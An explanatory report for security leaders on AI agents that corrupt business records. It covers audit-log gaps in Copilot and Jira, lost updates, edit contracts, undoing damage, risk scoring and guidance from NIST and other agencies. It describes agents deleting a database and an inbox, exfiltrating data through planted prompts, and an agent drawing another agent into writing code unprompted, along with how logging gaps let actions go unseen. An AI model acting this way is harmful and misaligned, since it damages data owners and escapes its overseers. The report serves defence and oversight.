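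Jira's history, by contrast, can show what changed without showing that an agent changed it. *When a Rovo agent updates a Jira issue*, an entry in Atlassian's public issue tracker, describes Rovo changing a task's estimate from 5 to 3. The history shows both numbers but attributes the change to the user, and the entry lists no workaround. Atlassian's *MCP tool invocations now in audit logs* says the organisation's audit log now records the tool, action and user for each MCP call, which helps with agents that connect through MCP. Separate agent accounts, which Atlassian offers in early access, should eventually make Rovo's own edits easier to identify.

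Atlassian's automation log can also mark a run as failed even though the agent's edits went through, according to Atlassian's *Automation audit log incorrectly reports "Agent invocation failed"*. An employee who relied on the log might run the agent again and make the same change twice.

Salesforce says its field history records who changed a value, when, and what the value was before. With an extra licence, Salesforce's *Field Audit Trail* keeps this history indefinitely for up to 200 fields per type of record. *Agent Platform Tracing* (Scott, 2026) describes a separate, searchable record of each model call and automated step in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. An investigator would have to match this record with the field history.

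### Missing entries in Copilot's logs

A log can also omit events it should contain. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found that Copilot could summarise a file without recording that it had opened it, if asked not to include a link to the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that this could also happen by accident. An employee preparing to join a competitor could have used this flaw to read confidential files unnoticed.

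Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled the full fix for 17 August. It didn't assign a CVE number, and told Pistachio that it had no plans to notify customers. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Office 365 for IT Pros learned of the gap from Korman's article, and its *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reported that the records again included SharePoint files. The fix didn't add the missing entries, so the lack of an entry from before mid-August 2025 is poor evidence that Copilot didn't open a file.

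Later that month, Datadog, which sells monitoring software, also found that Copilot Studio wasn't logging four kinds of administrative change, including removing an agent's login requirement and turning off its conversation log. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have made both changes, published the agent and extracted its data anonymously. Microsoft fixed the logging of all four by October, but logging for two soon became unreliable again. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that the problem remained in March, although Microsoft's engineers couldn't reproduce it.

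A company can test its logs each week by having an agent open a known file and make a known change, then checking that both were recorded. It should also export any logs it may need later. Microsoft keeps audit data for up to 180 days, or 365 with an E5 licence, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026). If somebody notices a wrong price 14 months after an agent entered it, the log entry for that change will probably be gone.

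### How an agent erases a colleague's edit

Some damage is easier to prevent at the moment of saving than to trace afterwards. In a lost update, two people or programs start from the same version of a file, and the second to save erases the first one's work. Suppose an agent has to change the title of a price list:

1. At 10:00, the agent reads the whole file, in which a pump costs £80.
2. At 10:01, a colleague corrects the price to £95 and saves.
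3. At 10:03, the agent saves the whole file with the new title. Its copy still has the old price, so the pump costs £80 again.

The user gets the title they wanted, and the log shows an authorised edit. Nobody has a reason to check the pump.

People can cause lost updates too, but agents are especially prone to them because models take so long to produce an answer. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may take seconds or minutes, while its tool calls take milliseconds. Suppose colleagues save changes to a file at random times, on average once every ten minutes. A program that takes five seconds between reading the file and saving it has about a 0.8% chance of missing an edit, while an agent that takes three minutes has about a 26% chance.

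*S-Bus* found silent overwriting in all 20 trials of a small test in which four agents wrote to the same entry at once. The test was designed to cause conflicts, but *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) also reproduced a lost update from a bug report about deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance. There seem to be no figures on how often such overwriting happens in companies' shared documents.

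Checking for conflicts when an agent saves a file is usually better than locking the file while the agent works, because a lock makes colleagues wait for the model. STORM, a system described in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), gives each file a version number that rises with every save. The agent has to state which version it read. If the file has changed since, STORM rejects the save and returns the current text with the differences marked, so the agent can redo its edit.

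Checking only the file that an agent saves can miss changes to other files it has read. For example, an agent may read a price list and then write a quote in another file while somebody changes the price. The quote is then out of date, even though nobody else has edited it. STORM therefore also checks the other files the agent has read. This works only if the system can identify those files, which is also a difficulty for audit logs.

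### How RevGuard limits an edit

A version check doesn't stop an agent from changing the wrong part of an up-to-date file. *REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines the check with a "contract" that limits what each edit can change. The contract specifies the starting version, the files the agent may read and change, the maximum number of changed lines, and passages that must remain. For a request to change a paper's title, the contract allows up to two changed lines in one file and protects the author's name and two section labels.

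The process works as follows:

1. A model reads the user's instruction and part of the workspace, then proposes a contract.
2. A second model reviews the proposal.
3. Ordinary software checks it against the files, removes some unnecessary restrictions and puts it into force. The agent can't loosen it while an edit is pending.
4. The agent prepares its edit without saving it.
5. Software checks the edit against the contract and generates an identifier from the starting version, the contract and the edit.
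6. The software saves the edit only if all three still match. If a colleague has changed the files, the agent has to start again from the current version or give up.

In the main test, two models worked on 12 tasks in documents written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The researchers deliberately introduced faults during the work, such as an unwanted change to the prepared edit. None of these faults reached the saved documents in 144 runs, and the agents completed the task in 136 of those runs, at an average cost of about eight cents.

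A larger test used 30 other tasks and three models. Chen and colleagues later added Git, the version-control software that programmers use to combine their changes.

| Method | Tasks completed | Introduced faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Small edits without a guard | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Small edits tied to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Git merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
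| Contract from one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

The Git result shows that ordinary version control can handle simultaneous edits but doesn't catch unwanted changes. Git compares the agent's version and the current version with the one they both started from, and keeps the changes from each. It handled all 36 runs involving simultaneous edits without saving a fault. In the other 144 runs, it completed only 17 tasks and saved all 123 faults, because an unwanted change can still merge without conflict.

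The second model may not be worth adding. In the main test, it improved 7 of 48 contracts by removing unnecessary restrictions, but the agents completed 46 of 48 tasks with or without it. In the larger test, they completed fewer tasks with it, and one review failed to produce a usable contract. RevGuard safely refused to edit anything, but Chen and colleagues treat the larger test as formally inconclusive because of this failure.

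RevGuard's tests covered small edits to LaTeX files and accidental faults, not attacks. The model that proposes the contract reads part of the workspace, so text planted there might cause it to allow too much. Vague requests are also a problem. If the purchasing manager asks the agent to make every update requested in the comments, a reasonable contract would allow a change to the bank account, and RevGuard cannot detect that the new number is false.

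### Why restoring a file may not undo the damage

Version history is useful when an agent has ruined a document and nobody has touched it since. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the system must have a complete copy of the earlier state, whoever is undoing the change must have permission to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The copy must also be stored where the agent can't delete it. PocketOS's recent backups were stored where an agent could.

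Restoring a file to undo an agent's edit can also erase changes that people have made since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and, in eight cases, had a second person edit it afterwards. Restoring the original file erased the second person's work every time. A more careful method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it left all eight files for a person to sort out. A merge removed the agent's edit and kept the second person's work in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. It left the other four files unchanged because both edits affected the same line.

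An undo command can remove the wrong change. In another test, a colleague saved work in Git after the agent had, and the usual command for undoing the last save removed the colleague's entry from the history and kept the agent's. The files were small and artificial, but an administrator who clicks "restore yesterday's version" on a busy customer database could wrongly remove many more changes.

Other damage occurs outside the file. Suppose an agent lowers the pump's price from £95 to £80 on Monday, and somebody notices on Thursday. By then, sales staff have sent 12 quotes, one customer has paid, and another agent has copied the price into a revenue forecast. Restoring the price list corrects future quotes, but not the 12 already sent or the forecast. If an agent later uses the forecast to update the price list, the wrong price will return.

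### Reversible, correctable and irreversible actions

A company can plan ahead by sorting agents' actions by how well it could undo or correct them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A reversible action can be undone exactly by another action. A correctable action can't be undone exactly, but a further action can produce an acceptable result. An irreversible action has no such remedy, or only an impractical one.

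| Tool | Reversible | Correctable | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewording a paragraph that nobody has used yet | Changing a delivery date that colleagues have already planned around | Sharing a confidential file that an outsider then reads |
| Chat | Saving an unsent draft | Posting the wrong ticket status, then a correction | Posting an employee's salary in a busy channel |
| Email | Moving a message to another folder | Sending a customer the wrong meeting time | Sending the customer list to a competitor |
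| Customer records | Changing a phone number when the system keeps the old one | Entering a discount that leads to a wrong invoice | Permanently deleting a record that has no backup |

An action can become harder to reverse over time. The company can correct the supplier's false account number until Friday's payment. After that, it needs the bank to recover the money, which may be impossible. Delaying risky actions therefore helps even if nobody reviews each one, because it leaves more time to notice a mistake while it is still easy to reverse.

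Deleting a work item in Jira removes it permanently, and Atlassian's *Audit activities in Jira* explains that only an earlier backup or export can bring it back. The log shows who deleted the item and when, but it doesn't restore the contents.

Classifying tools by name alone is unreliable. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 MCP tools on a five-level scale. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, they rated 115 irreversible and 31 exactly restorable. But when Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with AI help, his ratings matched the draft for 75 tools and were more severe for 67 of the other 73. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change. A company should therefore rate each action in its own setting, and treat any action it hasn't rated as irreversible.

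The agent's interface should make these differences clear. *Task-State Governance* (2026) recommends that an undo screen show which steps it will restore and mark those it can't. Otherwise, an employee who clicks "Undo all" could wrongly believe that this had recalled an email.

### Responding to a suspected bad change

Suppose finance finds the supplier's false account number after paying £10,000 to it. Someone should call the bank and hold further payments to the supplier immediately, since the chance of recovering the money may disappear while the investigation continues. The company can then deal with the agent and its changes in this order:

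1. **Stop the agent.** This includes scheduled runs, queued tasks and any other agents it has started. Otherwise it may repeat the change while people are correcting it. The company should also save the logs and the agent's memory before anyone deletes them.
2. **Revoke its grants.** Stopping the software doesn't cancel its tokens, and an attacker who has copied them could keep using them. In Google Workspace, an administrator can go from a log entry to a page for suspending flows or withdrawing one flow's access to Drive, though for now this covers only newer flows.
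3. **Find every record it touched.** The search should start from the agent's first suspicious run, not from the day someone noticed the problem. If the log names only the purchasing manager, the manager will have to help separate their own edits from the agent's. The sources it read may also lead to other agents that read the same false comment.
4. **Trace copies.** An account number is easy to search for in other records, messages, exported files and agents' memories. A false "credit approved" is much harder, because a later summary may use different words. Investigators then need to check which people and agents opened the record while it was wrong.
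5. **Restore the correct values.** The company should do this only after it has stopped other agents from using the copies, or one of them could write the false number back.
6. **Tell those affected.** They need to know what was wrong, for how long, what the correct value is and what they should do about it.

For the fifth step, software can restore many records safely by first checking that each still contains the value the agent wrote. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on a small database. The reversal worked when later edits affected other records, and made no change when someone had since edited the same record. If an agent wrongly changed a field in 400 customer records and staff have since edited that field in 20 of them, the company could restore 380 automatically and have someone check the other 20.

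The company should warn some people before the restoration is complete. A customer who is about to accept a wrong quote needs a warning that day, even if the company doesn't yet know how the price changed. Someone should also phone a contact at the supplier, using a number that was on file before the false comment appeared, because the attacker may still control the supplier employee's account and could read a warning sent there.

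## Deciding which agents to allow, restrict or remove

An inventory may list hundreds of agents, and a CISO can't review them all at once. Five questions help to show which need attention first:

1. Who can write what the agent reads?
2. What can it change?
3. Where can it send information?
4. How far can the company reverse its errors?
5. Who would notice an error?

*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy CISO, gives a similar list of four questions: what untrusted content an agent takes in, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could cause, and whether the company can tell its actions from a user's. Clinton puts the agent-specific risk "near zero" if an agent reads nothing that an attacker could have written. That is too optimistic for an agent that can edit or delete, because Summer Yue's inbox and PocketOS's database were both damaged without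 an attacker. The fourth and fifth questions matter for accidents as much as for attacks.

Scoring each answer from 0 to 3 makes it easier to compare agents.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write? | Only the user | Any employee | Invited outsiders | Anyone |
| What can it change? | Nothing | New notes and drafts | Some fields in existing records | Everything its user can edit |
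| Where can it send? | Nowhere | Named colleagues | Outsiders already on file | Any email or web address |
| How reversible is its worst likely error? | Nothing to reverse | Reversible exactly | Correctable | Irreversible |
| Who would notice? | Someone who checks beforehand | Someone the same day | Someone later, by chance | Probably nobody |

The scores are judgements, and two reasonable people could easily differ by a point or two. An agent with a low total can also have a dangerous combination of traits. It is worth adding a rule that no agent may work unsupervised, whatever its total, if anyone can add to what it reads and it can do something irreversible. The questions don't cover how confidential the material is, so an agent that summarises board meetings needs more care than others with the same score.

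### Four agents compared

These four agents are invented, but each resembles products that companies already use.

| Agent | Write | Change | Send | Reverse | Notice | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's personal assistant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 14 | Remove |
| Recruiting agent | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | Restrict |
| Customer-record agent | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 11 | Restrict |
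| Meeting summariser | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Allow |

An employee connected the personal assistant to work email without telling anyone. It can read, send and permanently delete messages, and it can open web pages. Anyone with an email address can write to it, and the IT department has no record of what it does. The company should revoke its access and offer the employee an approved assistant that drafts replies but can't send them.

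The recruiting agent reads résumés, scores candidates, changes their status and sends them emails, including rejections. A good candidate rejected by mistake may have taken another job by the time a recruiter finds out. The agent can keep scoring candidates and drafting emails, but a recruiter should send every message.

The customer-record agent reads support emails and can edit any field in a customer's record. It can't send anything, but nobody checks its edits. The company should let it update delivery notes and product preferences, and require an employee's approval for discounts, payment details and contact details. That lowers its score for changes from 3 to 2 and its total to 10.

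The meeting summariser saves a new note in a folder that only the employees who attended can open. An outside guest could say something misleading during the meeting, but the employees were there and can correct the note. The summariser reads only the meetings its user invites it to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies cite a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings as an example of excessive access.

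### What removing one permission does

Taking away the recruiting agent's permission to send email lowers its score for sending from 2 to 0. It also lowers the score for reversibility from 3 to 2, because a recruiter can still correct a bad assessment before the candidate hears about it. The total drops from 12 to 9, which is lower than the customer-record agent's total even after that agent is restricted. But the score for noticing errors stays at 2, since a recruiter who reads only the drafts to promising candidates won't see who was wrongly ranked last. Someone should also check a random sample of low-ranked résumés.

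The same change wouldn't lower the personal assistant's total. Its score for sending would stay at 3 because it could still put private data in a web address and open it, as Rovo did in PromptArmor's demonstration. Blocking web access as well would lower the total to 11, but the assistant would still break the rule against unsupervised irreversible actions because it could permanently delete email.

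Clinton recommends narrow restrictions, such as letting an agent draft documents but not send them, or search but never delete. Clinton warns that an agent with a browser or a command line may have another way to take a blocked action.

Adding a permission can matter just as much. If an update let the meeting summariser email its notes to every invitee, including outside guests, its total would rise from 7 to 9. The company should therefore repeat the assessment whenever a supplier adds a feature.

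### The same permissions with a better model

A new model can change what an agent does even if its permissions stay the same. Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to technical incidents. It could read logs, post in Slack and draft a report. In November 2025, Anthropic replaced its model, Claude Opus 4, with Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before the responsible person arrived. It then used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, to prepare a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live.

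Clinton concludes that the controls worked, which is fair, because the human review didn't depend on anyone predicting this behaviour. But the first assessment was incomplete. It listed only new documents and Slack messages as things the agent could change, although the agent could already reach another agent with more power. The answer to the second question should include whatever other agents will do when this one asks.

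In its assessment, Anthropic also counted its own logs as trusted content. Tenet's demonstration with firewall logs suggests this is risky, since logs often record text that outsiders send. A company should assume that anyone can write to its logs unless it has removed that text.

### Does an agent create new risk or inherit old weaknesses?

Security specialists disagree about how much of this is new, and the answer affects how a CISO should spend the budget.

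In *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, Cosgrove (2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Centric Consulting's *AI Agents Aren't Creating Security Problems, They're Revealing Them* lists familiar causes of these risks: employees who keep old access when they change jobs, permissions that administrators copy from one employee to the next, and "temporary" file sharing that nobody reviews.

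*Back to the Future*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the most detailed case for this view. It describes people sharing their passwords with agents and giving them keys that last for years and far more access than a task needs. Security teams have dealt with these problems for decades, and standards already exist for some of the remedies, such as short-lived tokens with narrow permissions.

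An incident at Amazon also fits this view. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour disruption to a system for exploring cloud costs. Amazon blamed "a misconfigured role" and said that any developer tool or person could have caused the same problem. Amazon makes Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions. Still, narrower permissions would have limited the disruption whatever caused it. Specialists quoted in IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) similarly blame the PocketOS deletion mainly on excessive access and poorly separated backups.

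Organisations that advised NIST widely agreed that agents pose novel security threats, according to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed the same consultation, which drew more than 80 substantive comments. Respondents usually argued that agents combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and long sequences of actions at machine speed. Anthropic and Microsoft also told NIST that existing definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Many of the organisations that responded sell agents or products for securing them, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the threats are novel.

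Mrityunjay Gautam, the CISO of the grocery delivery company Instacart, argues in *AI agents are the new insider threat* (Rasmussen, 2026) that companies should treat agents as "thinking entities" rather than ordinary software. Comparing agents to employees is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show that the risk is new, because companies have always had to deal with employees who misuse their access.

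The best argument that agents create a new risk is that access control determines who can change a field, but not whether the new value is right. Narrower permissions wouldn't have prevented the false ticket statuses in the Era benchmark or the damaged documents in DELEGATE-52. Employees make such mistakes too, but an agent can make them in hundreds of records before anyone checks its work.

The two sides are closer than their headlines suggest. NIST accepts that agents raise new problems, and Riggs and colleagues found wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting. The practical disagreement is over what to pay for:

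| Main concern | Spending it supports | Agent it would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Old weaknesses in access control | Removing unused permissions, replacing long-lived tokens, separating backups | The personal assistant |
| New kinds of error and attack | Testing agents with planted text, checking changed values against their sources, monitoring behaviour | The customer-record agent |

Most companies should start with access control, which also protects them against careless employees and ordinary hackers and will remain useful if models improve. Revoking the personal assistant's access costs almost nothing. After that, companies should pay for checks on agents that need to keep their write access.

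These checks needn't take much work. Suppose the customer-record agent makes 400 edits a week and 1% are wrong. An employee who compares 50 random edits a week with the original emails has about a 40% chance of finding an error in the first week, and nearly a 90% chance of finding one within four weeks. This wouldn't catch every error, but it would probably show that the agent has a problem.

A company can also test the argument by counting how many of its last ten agent incidents narrower access would have prevented. It should spend more on permissions if the count is eight, but more permission work will probably achieve little if the count is only two.

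### What official guidance recommends

By late 2026, the main official guidance on agents from NIST and the national cyber agencies consisted of voluntary advice, consultations and drafts.

| Guidance | Status | What it offers on altered data |
|---|---|---|
| Joint advice from six agencies in five countries | Advice from May 2026 | Rate actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require approval before an agent deletes critical records |
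| NIST's consultation on agent security | Request in January 2026, summary in May | Treats damage to integrity as a risk even when nobody has compromised the model |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Concept paper in February, later blog posts | Warns that broad access can lead to the deletion of whole datasets |
| Incident practices from three US agencies | Voluntary, October 2026 | Collect evidence, stop the activity and verify containment before restarting |
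| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Draft from November 2026 | Provides common terms for attacks such as data poisoning |
| OWASP's list of agent risks | Professional guidance, 2026 edition | Includes the poisoning of memory and context |

The joint advice that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026) is the most useful of these for a company that runs agents, because it covers their daily operation. In it, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that people, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. They also recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete audit records before it is carried out.

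They advise checking the critical parts of an agent's output against several sources, which is the most direct protection against false values. They also suggest having agents check one another, but this is less useful against a planted record, since two agents that read the same false comment will probably agree.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covered agents whose actions affect real systems, and Hansen reports that it was limited to those that can make "persistent changes" outside themselves. Wallsten and Oh Lam describe several replies that treat the origin of data as a security problem. Cloudflare, for example, proposed cryptographic proof of where data came from. This would help an agent distinguish a supplier's comment from a finance department's decision, but it wouldn't show that the comment was true.

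Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. At 99.9%, the customer-record agent would still make a wrong edit about once every two and a half weeks.

Much of NIST's other work is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026), from NIST's cybersecurity centre, consists mainly of questions, such as how a company might identify its agents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) provides a draft vocabulary for attacks and defences.

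NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that use them. Its definition of a control incident covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. Deleting records against the operator's instructions could qualify, but deleting them because an attacker planted an instruction to do so wouldn't. A company's incident plan should cover both.

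OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks goal hijacking first on its list for agents. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* also includes the exploitation of people's trust in agents and insecure communication between them. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list as based on real incidents. According to Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, OWASP also introduces "least agency", the principle that an agent should have only as much autonomy as its task requires. By that principle, the recruiting agent shouldn't send rejections on its own, even if its email permission is very narrow.

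NIST, OWASP, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies all favour limiting what agents can do. NIST and the agencies also recommend giving each agent its own identity. Their emphasis differs on human approval. The agencies want it for high-impact actions, while NIST warns of approval fatigue. A company can follow both by requiring approval only for a few serious actions.

The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is harder to reconcile with current practice. Read strictly, it would rule out the customer-record and recruiting agents even after the restrictions, because both handle personal data. A company may reasonably decide that the agents' benefits justify the risk, but an executive with the authority to accept that risk should do so in writing.

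### Who answers for an agent's actions

The agencies advise organisations to define in their own policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. A policy can make a manager accountable within the company, but it can't remove the company's duties to customers or candidates.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for keeping it accurate and secure. A company is therefore still responsible if its agent enters the wrong address in a customer's record. The regulation's definition of a personal data breach includes accidental alteration and loss, so a security failure that lets an agent overwrite customer records could count as a breach even if no data leaks.

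The regulation also requires a contract with any supplier that handles personal data on the company's behalf. A company is unlikely to have one for a personal assistant that an employee connected without permission. Limits on fully automated decisions with significant effects are another reason to have a recruiter, rather than the recruiting agent, decide whom to reject.

Contract law is less clear. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if nobody reviewed its actions. Other law governs the contract's terms, so the act doesn't settle whether a customer can insist on a 20% discount that an agent offered without approval.

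Within a company, Clinton considers an employee accountable for what an agent does when the employee directs it with their own access and watches it work, as for anything else done with their credentials. Clinton finds accountability ambiguous when an agent uses someone's access in systems that person isn't watching. This is Anthropic's approach, not a legal rule, but the ambiguity is a good reason to name an owner for every agent that runs unattended.

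Voluntary guidance may also gain legal weight. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use NIST's standards as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and expect insurers and government buyers to adopt them too, though they cite no case in which this has happened with agents. A CISO who records the answers to the five questions, the decision and the reasons for it will find it easier to show that the company took reasonable care.
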